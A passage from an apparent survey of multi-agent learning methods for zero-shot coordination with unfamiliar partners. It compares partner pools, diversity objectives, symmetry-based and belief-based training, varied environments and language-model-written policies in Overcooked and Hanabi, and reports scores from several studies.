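A rough calculation supports them. If each seed settles at random on one of nine equally good conventions, collecting all nine takes about 25 seeds on average, so 32 is a reasonable number. If a task instead has ten separate choices, each with two equally good options, collecting all 1,024 possible conventions would take about 7,700 seeds. A learner may not need to meet every combination, because it can learn to respond to each choice separately. Still, adding seeds is an inefficient way to find rare conventions, which is why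 later methods train partners to differ.

The method also needs a known, fixed reward. Every partner in the pool was trained to maximise the number of soups, plus a small bonus for each ingredient put in a pot. A person may also want to keep the counters clear or avoid being rushed, and the learner can't discover this from soup-maximising partners, however varied they are. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may be a poor partner if the reward poorly matches how people approach the task, and add that this is true of any method without human data. A clone can learn such habits from recordings that show them, without anyone having to state them as a reward.

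Finally, a varied pool doesn't prepare the learner for a new kitchen. Strouse and colleagues trained one agent for all five layouts but tested it on those same five. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate Fictitious Co-Play agent for each layout, as is common in later work, and these agents failed in kitchens they had not trained in.

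## How should the partners in a pool differ?

A pool built from random seeds can easily contain the same partner several times. Teiletche and colleagues showed this in a game where two agents must meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five groups of four self-play agents, using a different seed for each agent in a group, and recorded where each agent usually met its own copy. Only one group covered every landmark, and in another all four agents chose the western one. The groups covered 2.8 landmarks on average, about what four random choices would give, so duplicates can appear even when nothing goes wrong in training.

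Partners trained from different seeds can also share a bias, as the onion specialists did in the same researchers' Overcooked pools. Adding more seeds then mostly adds more onion carriers.

### Rewarding different actions

Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) encourages the agents in a pool to behave differently by adding a bonus for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their trajectories, the sequences of states and actions they produce. This divergence is zero when all the agents behave alike and grows as their behaviour becomes easier to tell apart.

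Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use a bonus that is cheaper to compute. Each agent still plays with its own copy, but it maximises

Σ_t [ R_t + α · H(π̄(· | s_t)) ], where π̄ = (1/n) Σ_i π_i

R_t is the ordinary reward, π̄ is the average policy of the n agents, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. In effect, an agent earns extra reward for an action that the pool as a whole rarely takes, and α sets the weight of this bonus.

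The entropy of the average policy depends on how random each agent is and how much the agents disagree. Suppose two cooks reach a fork in the kitchen. If one always goes clockwise and the other always goes counterclockwise, the average policy is fifty-fifty and its entropy is 0.69. If both toss a coin, the average policy and the entropy bonus are the same, but the pool contains two copies of the same partner. The coin-tossers may lose some ordinary reward by colliding with their copies. Where the choice of route doesn't affect the score, the objective has the same value for both pools.

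Zhao and colleagues' measurements do not resolve this ambiguity. With α at 0.04, the pool's entropy in Counter Circuit reached 1.791. The maximum for six actions is 1.792, so the pool as a whole was choosing almost uniformly at random. In their recordings, five pairs trained without the bonus followed much the same routine. Pairs trained with it were less synchronised, and one cook dropped an onion in a random spot, which could be a new way of cooking or just noise.

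Still, the bonus can help. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained learners with pools of 36 partners and tested them with behaviour-cloned models of people. In Counter Circuit, the learner trained with the maximum-entropy pool averaged about 110 points, compared with 94 for the Fictitious Co-Play pool and 57 for the trajectory-diversity pool. In Coordination Ring, the scores were 163, 161 and 146, respectively. Rewarding different paths was worse than relying on seeds and old checkpoints, at least in this implementation.

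*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets more variety from a pool of the same size by creating a new partner in each round of training. The new partner acts on a randomly weighted average of several agents' action probabilities. When paired with a human proxy, the learner outscored earlier ones on all five layouts, although it also had a module for estimating its partner's skill, and removing either that module or the averaging lowered the scores. Averaging can't produce an action that no agent in the pool takes, and blending a clockwise cook with a counterclockwise one produces a cook who wavers between the two directions.

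### Rewarding incompatibility

Two cooks can walk different routes while dividing the work in the same way, and a learner that works well with one will work well with the other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore compares cooks by having them exchange partners, not by their routes. The cooks have different conventions if the score collapses after the exchange, and only trivial differences if it stays high.

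Several methods turn this test into a training objective, among them LIPO, BRDiv and Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi. They look for agents with high self-play and low cross-play scores. LIPO trains the whole pool at once, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) warns can make training unstable. CoMeDi adds one agent at a time and freezes the earlier ones. Leaving aside a correction described below, a new agent π_n maximises

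J(π_n, π_n) − α · J(π_n, π*)

where π* is whichever existing agent π_n works best with, and α is now the weight on cross-play.

Sarkar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a game where neither player sees the other's moves. Many conventions lead to one prize and are compatible with each other, while a single convention leads to a second prize and is incompatible with all the others. A method that rewarded different actions usually filled its pool with conventions that lead to the first prize, because there are more of them. When the researchers instead trained a second agent to have a low cross-play score with the first, it consistently found the rare convention.

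### Partners who fail on purpose

An agent can also lower its cross-play score by being a bad partner. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a common-payoff game in which player X chooses A or B and player Y chooses C, D or E:

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A sensible pool of two pairs would have one pair playing A with C and the other B with E. Both pairs score 1, and both mixed pairs score 0. If the first pair's Y switches from C to D, that pair still scores 0.9, but the other pair's X, which plays B, now scores -1 with this Y instead of 0. If the objective subtracts cross-play scores from self-play scores with equal weight, its total rises from 2 to 2.9. The switch raises the total whenever the weight on cross-play is more than 0.1 times the weight on self-play. But D isn't a useful convention, because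 C scores higher than D whatever X does.

This harms a learner that trains with the pool. Suppose the learner plays X for a single round and can't tell which partner it has. If C and E are equally likely, A and B both average 0.5. If D replaces C, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0. The learner therefore learns to play A and scores nothing with anyone who plays E, even though E is a good convention.

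In longer games, agents can first check who they are playing with. In Sarkar and colleagues' example, a cook opens by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of the cook picks up the plate, and the two start cooking. If the partner ignores the plate, the cook ruins the game. This *handshake* takes a few timesteps and makes two cooks with the same cooking routine look completely incompatible.

CoMeDi's correction is called mixed-play. Some training games begin with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves. At an unannounced moment the agent's own copy takes over as partner, and only the reward after that moment counts. The full objective is

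J(π_n, π_n) − α · J(π_n, π*) + β · J_M(π_n, π*)

where J_M is the mixed-play reward. An agent that gives up on the game after a failed handshake now loses points, because its copy may be about to inherit the mess.

The weight β can be set too low or too high. Sarkar and colleagues tried several values in a game where two players on a short line must keep moving and try to land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. With β at 0, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games, and the new agent scored only 1.62 out of 2 when paired with its own copy. With β at 0.5, nobody stepped off, and the new agent scored the full 2 with its copy. With β at 1, the new agent reproduced the first agent's convention in 24% of games.

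The researchers also tested CoMeDi with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for the same method without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. This is good evidence that bad-faith agents make a pool worse, but the final agent learned through self-play and imitation of the pool's eight conventions, not by playing with the frozen pool. People also used fewer conventions than the pool contained. According to the researchers' classifier, 20 of the 25 mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found.

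Mixed-play cannot help in the payoff table above, because the game ends after one move, before a copy can take over. Lauffer and colleagues found that it also failed in Cramped Room. CoMeDi agents scored 220 with their copies but 2 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser whenever their partner wasn't a copy.

Lauffer and colleagues' own repair requires every partner to be a best response to at least one possible teammate:

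π_i ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

This excludes D, since no choice by X makes D the best reply. Their method, rational policy gradient, enforces the rule by giving each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent tries only to score well, almost always with its manipulator. The manipulator's job is to make the pool diverse, and it can do so only by playing in a way that steers what the agent learns. It calculates how its behaviour will change the agent's next learning step and adjusts accordingly. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

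With this method, agents in Cramped Room scored 240 both with copies of themselves and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the layout contains very little genuine variety. That conclusion is too strong, because each agent also played a small share of its training games with the other agents in the pool, which would raise their cross-play scores whatever conventions the layout allowed. A self-play agent had also failed to cooperate in this kitchen with the same researchers' counterclockwise cook, a sensible partner. The method takes roughly six times as long as self-play, and there is no proof that the agents end up rational.

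People are not always rational partners, and irrational partners can be useful in training. The half-trained checkpoints in Fictitious Co-Play are probably not best responses to any partner, yet the learner did much worse without them. Clumsy partners and saboteurs both hurt the team's results, but a learner can compensate for a clumsy partner's mistakes.

### One partner for each best response

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) offers a standard for deciding which differences between partners matter. A *coverage set* is a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. By this standard, a pool needs one partner for each policy in the minimum set, with that policy as the partner's best response, and additional partners add nothing.

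In the payoff table, X only ever needs policies A and B. A is the best response to a partner who plays C, and B is the best response to one who plays E, so two partners are enough. A is also the best response to D, so a partner who plays D is redundant as well as harmful. The same reasoning explains why a clumsy partner can be worth including. In Garrido-Merchán's three-action game, the safe action, C, is never the best response in a pool with one partner who always plays A and one who always plays B, but it is the best response to a partner who picks at random.

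The argument assumes that the learner can recognise which response its partner calls for and carry it out in any state. Real learners need practice at both, so a second partner that calls for the same response may still help. In Gessler and colleagues' button game, the random Alice was useful because she showed Bob unfamiliar bulbs. Nobody can list the best responses in a game as large as Overcooked. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues still considered it unclear how to build a pool that captures the full range of partners an agent is likely to meet.

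One approach is to search for the gaps in what the learner can already do. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, measure them by *regret*:

regret = J(BR(π), π) − J(learner, π)

The learner's regret with partner π is the difference between what the best possible teammate would score with π and what the learner scores. The ROTATE method freezes the learner and trains a new partner to make the learner's regret large. It then freezes that partner, adds it to the pool and trains the learner again. A partner with whom everyone scores zero produces no regret, so a new partner gains nothing by obstructing every teammate.

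Regret alone can still favour sabotage. If the learner plays B in the payoff table, partner C causes a regret of 1 and partner D a regret of 1.9. ROTATE therefore adds a bonus for the score that the partner could achieve with its ideal teammate. It applies this bonus in every state that training visits, including those reached only through the learner's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that Lauffer and colleagues' rule lacks this protection, because a partner can be a best response to one teammate and still behave terribly in states that this teammate never reaches. But the bonus may not be enough to stop ROTATE from preferring D, which scores 0.9 points out of 1 with its ideal teammate. The bonus would need nine times the weight of the regret before ROTATE preferred C.

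In a five-round game with an explicit sabotage move, a partner trained to maximize regret measured from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partner almost never did. ROTATE's learner had the highest average score of seven methods on foraging and on every Overcooked layout except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can manage alone. The test teammates were self-play agents, BRDiv agents and hand-written programs. In Counter Circuit, a moderate bonus for the partner's competence worked best, so the most cooperative partners were not the best ones to train with.

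How often the learner meets each partner also matters. Zhao and colleagues give the learner more games with the partners it does worst with, so that it can't raise its average by concentrating on easy ones. Wang and colleagues draw partners evenly, because a learner may otherwise spend its training on conflicts that no single policy can resolve. The two aims are at odds, and Wang and colleagues leave combining them to future work.

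### Partners with other preferences and other jobs

All the objectives so far assume that partners want the reward the game gives. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen, Distant Tomato, where this assumption fails. Cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner trained by Fictitious Co-Play made onion soup, and so did the learner. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the learner put onions in the same pot and spoiled the soup.

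Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives partners private preferences. The designer lists events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. For each partner, the program draws a random weight w_k for every event k, and the partner maximises

R_w = Σ_k w_k · φ_k

where φ_k counts how often event k happens. The partner trains with a companion that wants the ordinary reward, and then joins the frozen pool. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. The proof covers all possible rewards, however, while the method searches only weighted sums of the listed events. A preference for tomatoes is easy to express this way. A dislike of being rushed is not.

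With a scripted cook who only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 and the three other agents scored between 16 and 23. Sixty people, divided among five layouts, also played with the agents. All the agents scored about the same with people in the two simplest kitchens. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, the new agent averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others, largely because it used a pot that they neglected. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a person's half-filled pot. It did about as well as the others with people who preferred onions, so preparing for other preferences did little to reduce its performance.

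Many random weightings lead to the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues keep only partners whose event counts differ. When they skipped this step, the pool grew from 36 partners to 54, but the learner did worse in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They conclude that duplicate partners can hurt the learner's performance. But skipping the step also reduced the share of maximum-entropy partners from half to a third. This may explain some of the loss, because removing those partners altogether also lowered the score in Counter Circuit.

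Teiletche and colleagues' *PopGen*, from October 2026, uses a language model instead of a mathematical measure of diversity to make the partners differ. The model describes distinct ways of playing in plain words, such as a cook who specialises in loading pots, and then writes a program for each. A second model checks whether each program's play fits its description and gives feedback for another attempt. The finished programs form the frozen pool.

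Each of the four hand-written test partners leaves part of the job undone. The average scores in Overcooked, which here rewards intermediate steps as well as deliveries, were:

| Partner | PopGen | Self-play pool | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
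| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for cooked soup and serves it | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

The two partners who only serve need the learner to fetch onions, but the learner from the self-play pool never fetched any. With the partner who only loads onions, it picked up a dish 22 times per game but never started the pot. CoMeDi's learner loaded onions with the servers but served almost no soup with the partner who only loaded. PopGen's learner switched jobs depending on its partner, loading about five onions per game with the servers and almost none with the loaders.

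PopGen had the best average score of the five, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over CoMeDi is uncertain. The self-play baseline was also weak. Serving soup made up a negligible share of the actions of each of the 20 self-play agents behind it, even when the agent played with its own copy, so a learner could hardly learn the whole task from them. Better-trained partners might have narrowed the gap.

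An experiment by Teiletche and colleagues is consistent with the coverage argument. They kept the pool at eight partners but varied how many distinct behaviours it contained. With one or two, every learner failed almost completely with at least one test partner. The worst scores rose sharply from three behaviours upwards, and the average hardly improved beyond four. This kitchen has only a few jobs to divide, so a handful of specialists may cover them. The test partners differed in which job they did, which is easy for a language model to describe, and no people took part. A person who does every job but always blocks the same corner would be a harder test.

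## Can an agent learn to work with strangers without frozen partners?

A designer has to train a pool of partners before the learner can start, and the learner may still meet a kind of partner that the pool lacks. Several methods avoid the need for a pool by returning to self-play and changing something else, so that two copies of an agent gain less from a private convention.

### Relabelling the game

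Hu and colleagues, who devised the lever game, proposed a method called *Other-Play* that relies on symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping levers 4 and 7 is a symmetry because both pay 1. Swapping lever 4 with the odd lever isn't, because the odd lever pays 0.9. In each training game, the program draws a symmetry φ at random and applies it to one copy of the agent. Training then maximises the average score

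E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ]

An agent that always pulls lever 4 scores 1 in self-play. Under Other-Play, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine better levers, so the average falls to 0.11. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so an agent that always pulls it scores 0.9. An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability p scores 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, however it divides its other pulls, which is highest when p is 1. In the experiment, Other-Play agents settled on the odd lever and scored 0.9 both with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

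Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings, but its ranks aren't, because players must build each stack in order. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24.0 points with their own copies and 2.5 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.3. An extra training task unrelated to symmetry, predicting whether each card is playable, raised it to 17.7 without Other-Play and 22.1 with it. Much of the difficulty with cross-play in Hanabi therefore came from something other than arbitrary choices between colours.

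The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. They averaged 15.8 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a strong self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = .004). This is encouraging for a method that uses no human data, although 20 games with each agent is a small test.

Other-Play requires the designer to list the symmetries beforehand. Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked these symmetries differ between kitchens, so no single list works for all of them. Other-Play also removes only conventions that depend on telling symmetrical things apart. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change that convention, so Other-Play doesn't discourage it, and a stranger has no way to guess it.

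### Ignoring what a signal might secretly mean

*Off-Belief Learning*, which some of the same researchers published in 2021, deals with such codes more directly. The learner interprets its partner's past moves as if a known reference policy, typically one that acts at random, had chosen them, but it expects future moves to be competent.

In the guessing game with the cat and the dog, a random Alice would send "on" equally often for either animal, so Bob's belief after seeing "on" is

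P(cat | on) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

He learns nothing from the signal, so his guess earns 0 on average. Paying to show him the pet earns 7, so Alice learns to do that. Separate runs reach the same answer because there are no arbitrary choices left. The researchers can then use the finished policy as the reference for another round of training, in which the learner interprets a hint as if it came from that sensible but literal player. The reference policy is frozen during each round, but the learner uses it only to interpret moves and never has to score well with it.

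Off-Belief Learning requires the designers of both agents to start from the same reference policy. Chirra and colleagues add that training needs a simulator that can play out imagined continuations, and that the repeated rounds take a lot of computation. In their tests, agents from the fourth round averaged 24.1 points in Hanabi with copies of themselves and 23.8 in cross-play. The method did less well in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at hidden cards and move them into groups. There, fourth-round agents scored 4.5 with copies of themselves and 2.8 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents scored 4.8 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues did not test Off-Belief Learning in OvercookedV2, but they expected it to discover the button that reveals the recipe and to struggle in kitchens without such a button.

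### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Neither of these methods is meant to prepare an agent for a new kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, made the kitchen itself the source of variety. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play in which the layout changes from game to game:

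maximise E_m [ J_m(π, π) ], where m is a randomly generated layout

The first test of CEC was a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. In a fixed layout, a self-play pair can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" or on the reverse, so agents from different runs can clash when paired. CEC training moves the agents and the squares at the start of each game. In the fixed layout, which they had never practised, CEC agents averaged 0.93 in cross-play, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that responded perfectly to either convention would score about 0.96.

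CEC's cross-play score in the fixed layout fell sharply, to 0.40, when the researchers added two pink squares and rewarded the agents for occupying either both green squares or both pink ones. This was still better than the 0.25 of agents trained with a frozen pool and the 0.08 of ordinary self-play agents, but the drop suggests that changing the layout helps less when there are more equally good ways to coordinate.

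For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, scatters the pots, onions, plates and serving hatches around them, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They excluded the five original kitchens from training, but the generated ones shared their walls, so the test kitchens differed from the training kitchens mainly in where the objects were placed.

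The strongest rival was Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), which they trained separately on each original layout. E3T is also a form of self-play, but it makes one copy unreliable by mixing random actions into its policy:

π_partner = (1 − ε) · π + ε · random

In E3T, the partner isn't frozen, because it changes whenever the learner does. With ε at 0.5, half the partner's moves are random. E3T also trains a network to predict what the partner will do next.

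In cross-play on the five original layouts, CEC agents scored higher on average than E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained there. On 100 newly generated layouts, the E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero, though this was a harsh test because each had seen only one kitchen. Jha and colleagues think these agents had memorised low-level sequences, such as walking to the third square from the left and interacting, instead of learning to find an onion and put it in a pot. Even CEC agents lost some of their generality after a further 100 million timesteps of training in a single kitchen, as their cross-play scores rose in that kitchen but fell in new ones.

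Eighty people then played with the agents, half of them in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. They scored higher with CEC agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents (p < .001) but lower than with E3T agents. Yet they rated CEC agents above those from every other method, including on how well the agents adapted and how enjoyable they were to play with. CEC agents also collided with people least often.

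Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the other player's way. Such an agent accommodates a person even when the person's plan is poor, which may be pleasant for the person but means the pair makes less soup. Another reason E3T scored higher is that it had trained in the test kitchens and CEC had not. Some participants also played with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen, and they found these the most frustrating.

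### Varying both

Changing the kitchen in every game doesn't stop two copies of an agent from sharing a private rule. Zhang and colleagues used CEC to train the agents that did badly with unfamiliar partners in their foraging game. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also practised with a pool of frozen partners.

This failure is unsurprising because both copies in CEC see the same layout, so a rule such as "go to whichever goal is further left" works wherever the goals are. It fails only with a partner that follows another rule, such as "go to whichever goal is higher", and an agent in self-play never meets one. Varying the layout removes conventions tied to a particular place, but it can leave general ones intact. Other-Play avoids this, at least for the symmetries on its list, by showing the two copies differently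 labelled versions of the same game.

Jha and colleagues tried to vary the partners by combining CEC with E3T's random moves, but the average cross-play score on the original layouts dropped from 131 to 28. They suspect that training with both noisy partners and changing kitchens requires a larger network and more time.

Zhang and colleagues succeeded in November 2026 with a frozen pool. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains six agents by CEC and keeps an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each, which makes 18 partners. A new learner then meets a random partner in a random kitchen:

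maximise E_{m, k} [ J_m(π, π_k) ]

In the study with 73 people, CECP agents scored highest, and people found them more adaptable and less frustrating than the five other kinds of agent, including CEC agents. CECP agents also outscored CEC agents in 100 new kitchens.

The frozen pool doesn't fully explain CECP's results, because the learner's cross-play scores were clearly lower without its extra task of predicting the next state. The pool also wasn't unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners' actions diverged and got 0.30, about the same as for a Fictitious Co-Play pool and less than the 0.43 for a CoMeDi pool. CECP also takes seven full training runs, one for each of the six partner agents and one for the learner, while CEC takes one. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC when paired with people.

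Partners can also be varied without being frozen. In *State-Blocked Coordination*, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* introduced in May 2026, a second policy learns alongside the learner and loses points for coming near a randomly chosen state:

r′ = r − α / (distance to the blocked state + small constant)

If the blocked state is a stretch of corridor, the second policy learns to go around it. If it is the only place to pick up a plate, the policy can hardly cook at all, so the program chooses such states less often as training goes on. The learner spends half its games with partners that avoid blocked states and half with a copy of itself, and it always earns the ordinary reward. It isn't told which state its partner is avoiding.

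In Counter Circuit, this learner averaged 168 points in cross-play, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play, 52 for CEC and 38 for E3T. It scored only 38 when it practised only with a copy of itself, and 69 when it practised only with partners that avoided blocked states. In tests with 40 people, it scored highest on all five layouts. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its settings for each environment. They also trained E3T for 30 million timesteps, whereas Jha and colleagues had trained it for 3 billion, which may be why it did so much worse here.

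These results make it doubtful that freezing is essential. Freezing keeps partners from becoming alike, but so does a penalty that differs from game to game. Neither study tested the same varied partners both frozen and unfrozen, so we can't tell what freezing itself contributes.

### Policies written as code

On 30 November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported results from a method that trains no neural network for the game. They gave a language model the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. They told the model to score as highly as possible with partner programs written independently in other runs, and to avoid private conventions. The model could test a draft by having it play with a copy of the same draft, then revise it, but it couldn't see programs from other runs, the game's source code or the internet. They worded the instructions differently for each of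 the six runs, so that the programs couldn't match merely because their prompts did. A finished program plays without the model's help.

Their main test was OvercookedV2, in which only one cook sees the recipe. In the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, that cook can pay 5 points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other. The Test-Time kitchens have no button, but the cooks find out whether each soup they deliver was the right one. In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor such feedback, and the best clue is which ingredient the informed cook puts in the pot. A wrong soup loses 20 points, so a pair that misunderstands each other can finish below zero. The table shows average cross-play scores, with Gessler and colleagues' results for the three older methods:

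| Kitchen | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra's programs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
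| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |

In three of these kitchens, both models' programs scored higher with strangers than ordinary self-play agents did with their own copies. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

The table is a poor test of what a good frozen pool could do. Gessler and colleagues used a small pool for Fictitious Co-Play, and its agents scored no more than 95 in any kitchen, even when paired with copies of themselves. Chirra and colleagues added two other methods that use pools, maximum-entropy training and GAMMA. Neither averaged more than 17 in cross-play, apart from one score of 83. Most of these agents had barely learned to make the right soup with any partner, let alone to understand a stranger's signals.

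The programs' code shows how they managed this. In a Test-Time kitchen, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs puts a marker on a counter and checks which ingredient the other cook fetches. It keeps using signals that worked and tries another if nothing happens. When the same program plays the uninformed cook and the signal changes halfway through a dish, it may infer that it is making the wrong soup and set the dish aside. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 assigns weights to 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates the weights after deliveries. This method resembles type inference in ad hoc teamwork, except that the types are ways of signalling and a language model wrote the library of types.

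*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* found earlier in 2026 that programs written by older models coordinated badly even in simple games. Those models had only one attempt, but better models account for much of the improvement since then. GPT-6 Astra, with a single attempt and no testing, wrote programs that beat the best older method in nine of ten environments. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged only 8 and 4 in the two Test-Time kitchens even after revising its programs.

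Whether a more capable model writes a more cooperative program can depend on its instructions. Chirra and colleagues repeated the OvercookedV2 experiment with instructions to maximise the self-play score alone. Stronger models achieved higher self-play scores, but the gap between self-play and cross-play also widened because they were better at inventing specialised conventions. When the instructions mentioned unknown partners, the models used the same ability to write compatible programs.

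### Hanabi with and without written conventions

Hanabi is a harder test of prior knowledge because the conventions people use are partly arbitrary. Chirra and colleagues ran the task twice, once with only the rules and once with a beginner's guide to the conventions of online players. They tested the programs with Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies and with the program that Hanabi players had built to follow their conventions. The average two-player scores were:

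| Agent | Own copy | Cross-play | Human proxies | Players' program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a high entropy coefficient | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the guide | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
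| Hybrid built on GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The two older methods produce agents that play almost perfectly with one another and badly with the players' program. The guide made a large difference with that program, which averages 21.1 when paired with a copy of itself. The guide made little difference with the human proxies. Claude Fable 5.1's average with them was slightly lower with the guide, though the drop could be due to chance. The recorded players may have used the conventions more loosely than the guide describes, or used other conventions as well.

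The programs also learned a three-player manoeuvre called the finesse from the guide. One player hints at a card that isn't playable yet, and the player in between infers that they hold the missing card and plays it unseen. GPT-6 Astra's programs never completed a finesse without the guide, but with it they did so in 32% of opportunities, compared with 48% for the players' own program.

Even with the guide, the programs scored two or three points less with their own copies than the trained networks did. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game implies about the cards. That is why they built the hybrid, a recurrent network that learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from the program:

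loss = self-play loss − λ · E[ log π(the program's action) ], with λ = 0.2

The hybrid scored even higher with the players' program than that program does with a copy of itself. This method brings back a fixed policy, but as an example for the network to follow rather than a partner to play with.

### How much did the models already know?

A language model may have read about these games, their standard layouts and their solutions, so Chirra and colleagues asked the models what they knew. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe what makes them difficult, yet its programs outscored every older method in cross-play. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but no model could draw any of them exactly. In Hanabi, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points for explaining the beginners' conventions, but 42% to 75% for applying them to example positions.

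In two new kitchens that the researchers also designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play and 74 and 81 with their own copies. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 with their own copies, but only 31 and 36 in cross-play.

This is good evidence against memorised solutions, but it doesn't rule out more general shared knowledge, and Chirra and colleagues don't claim that it does. Two models trained on much of the same text may both tend to stand on the left to signal the first recipe and on the right for the second, just as two people from the same town might both think of the station as a meeting place. That would help with human partners only as far as people tend to make the same choices, and no people played with these programs.

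The Hanabi results without the guide are a partial check. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with the players' program, nearly three times Off-Belief Learning's score, so the model's defaults are at least closer to that community's than Off-Belief Learning's are. But the model could recall most of the conventions when asked, so its score may reflect knowledge of Hanabi rather than a general sense of what people find natural.

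### What a frozen pool still adds

The foraging game is the clearest case for using frozen partners when environments already vary, because training with them can teach the learner that a competent partner may prefer the other goal. A few partners may be enough, since Zhang and colleagues used only six separately trained agents. The benefit should be small where the layout makes one division of work obvious, and larger where several divisions are equally good.

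A language model already knows some of what it would learn from training with a pool of partners. Chirra and colleagues warned the models in the instructions that partners might use other strategies, roles and signals, and the stronger models could work out what those might be. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partner programs during its two hours, without being told to, and tested its draft with them. These programs served much the same purpose as a pool.

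Prior knowledge is least likely to replace frozen partners when people's habits are arbitrary and nobody has written them down. Even in Hanabi, where a guide exists, the best hybrid scored slightly lower with the human proxies than Dizdarević and colleagues' best response to a clone of all their human games. That clone had an advantage, though, because it shared its data with the proxies. Where there is no guide, a model of recorded play may be the only way to learn how a particular group of people moves around the stove. Chirra and colleagues didn't give their models recordings or clones to practise with, so we don't yet know how much a frozen human model would add to a program that already adapts well.

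## When does training with a fixed partner teach exploitation?

A frozen partner can't adapt to how the learner treats it, so training can reward behaviour that a person would resent. If the two share a reward, the learner may leave the work to its partner. If the partner is a model of people, the learner may exploit a mistake that a real person would not make. If the two have separate rewards, the learner may raise its own by lowering its partner's. Each problem has a different remedy, so a designer has to know which one is occurring.

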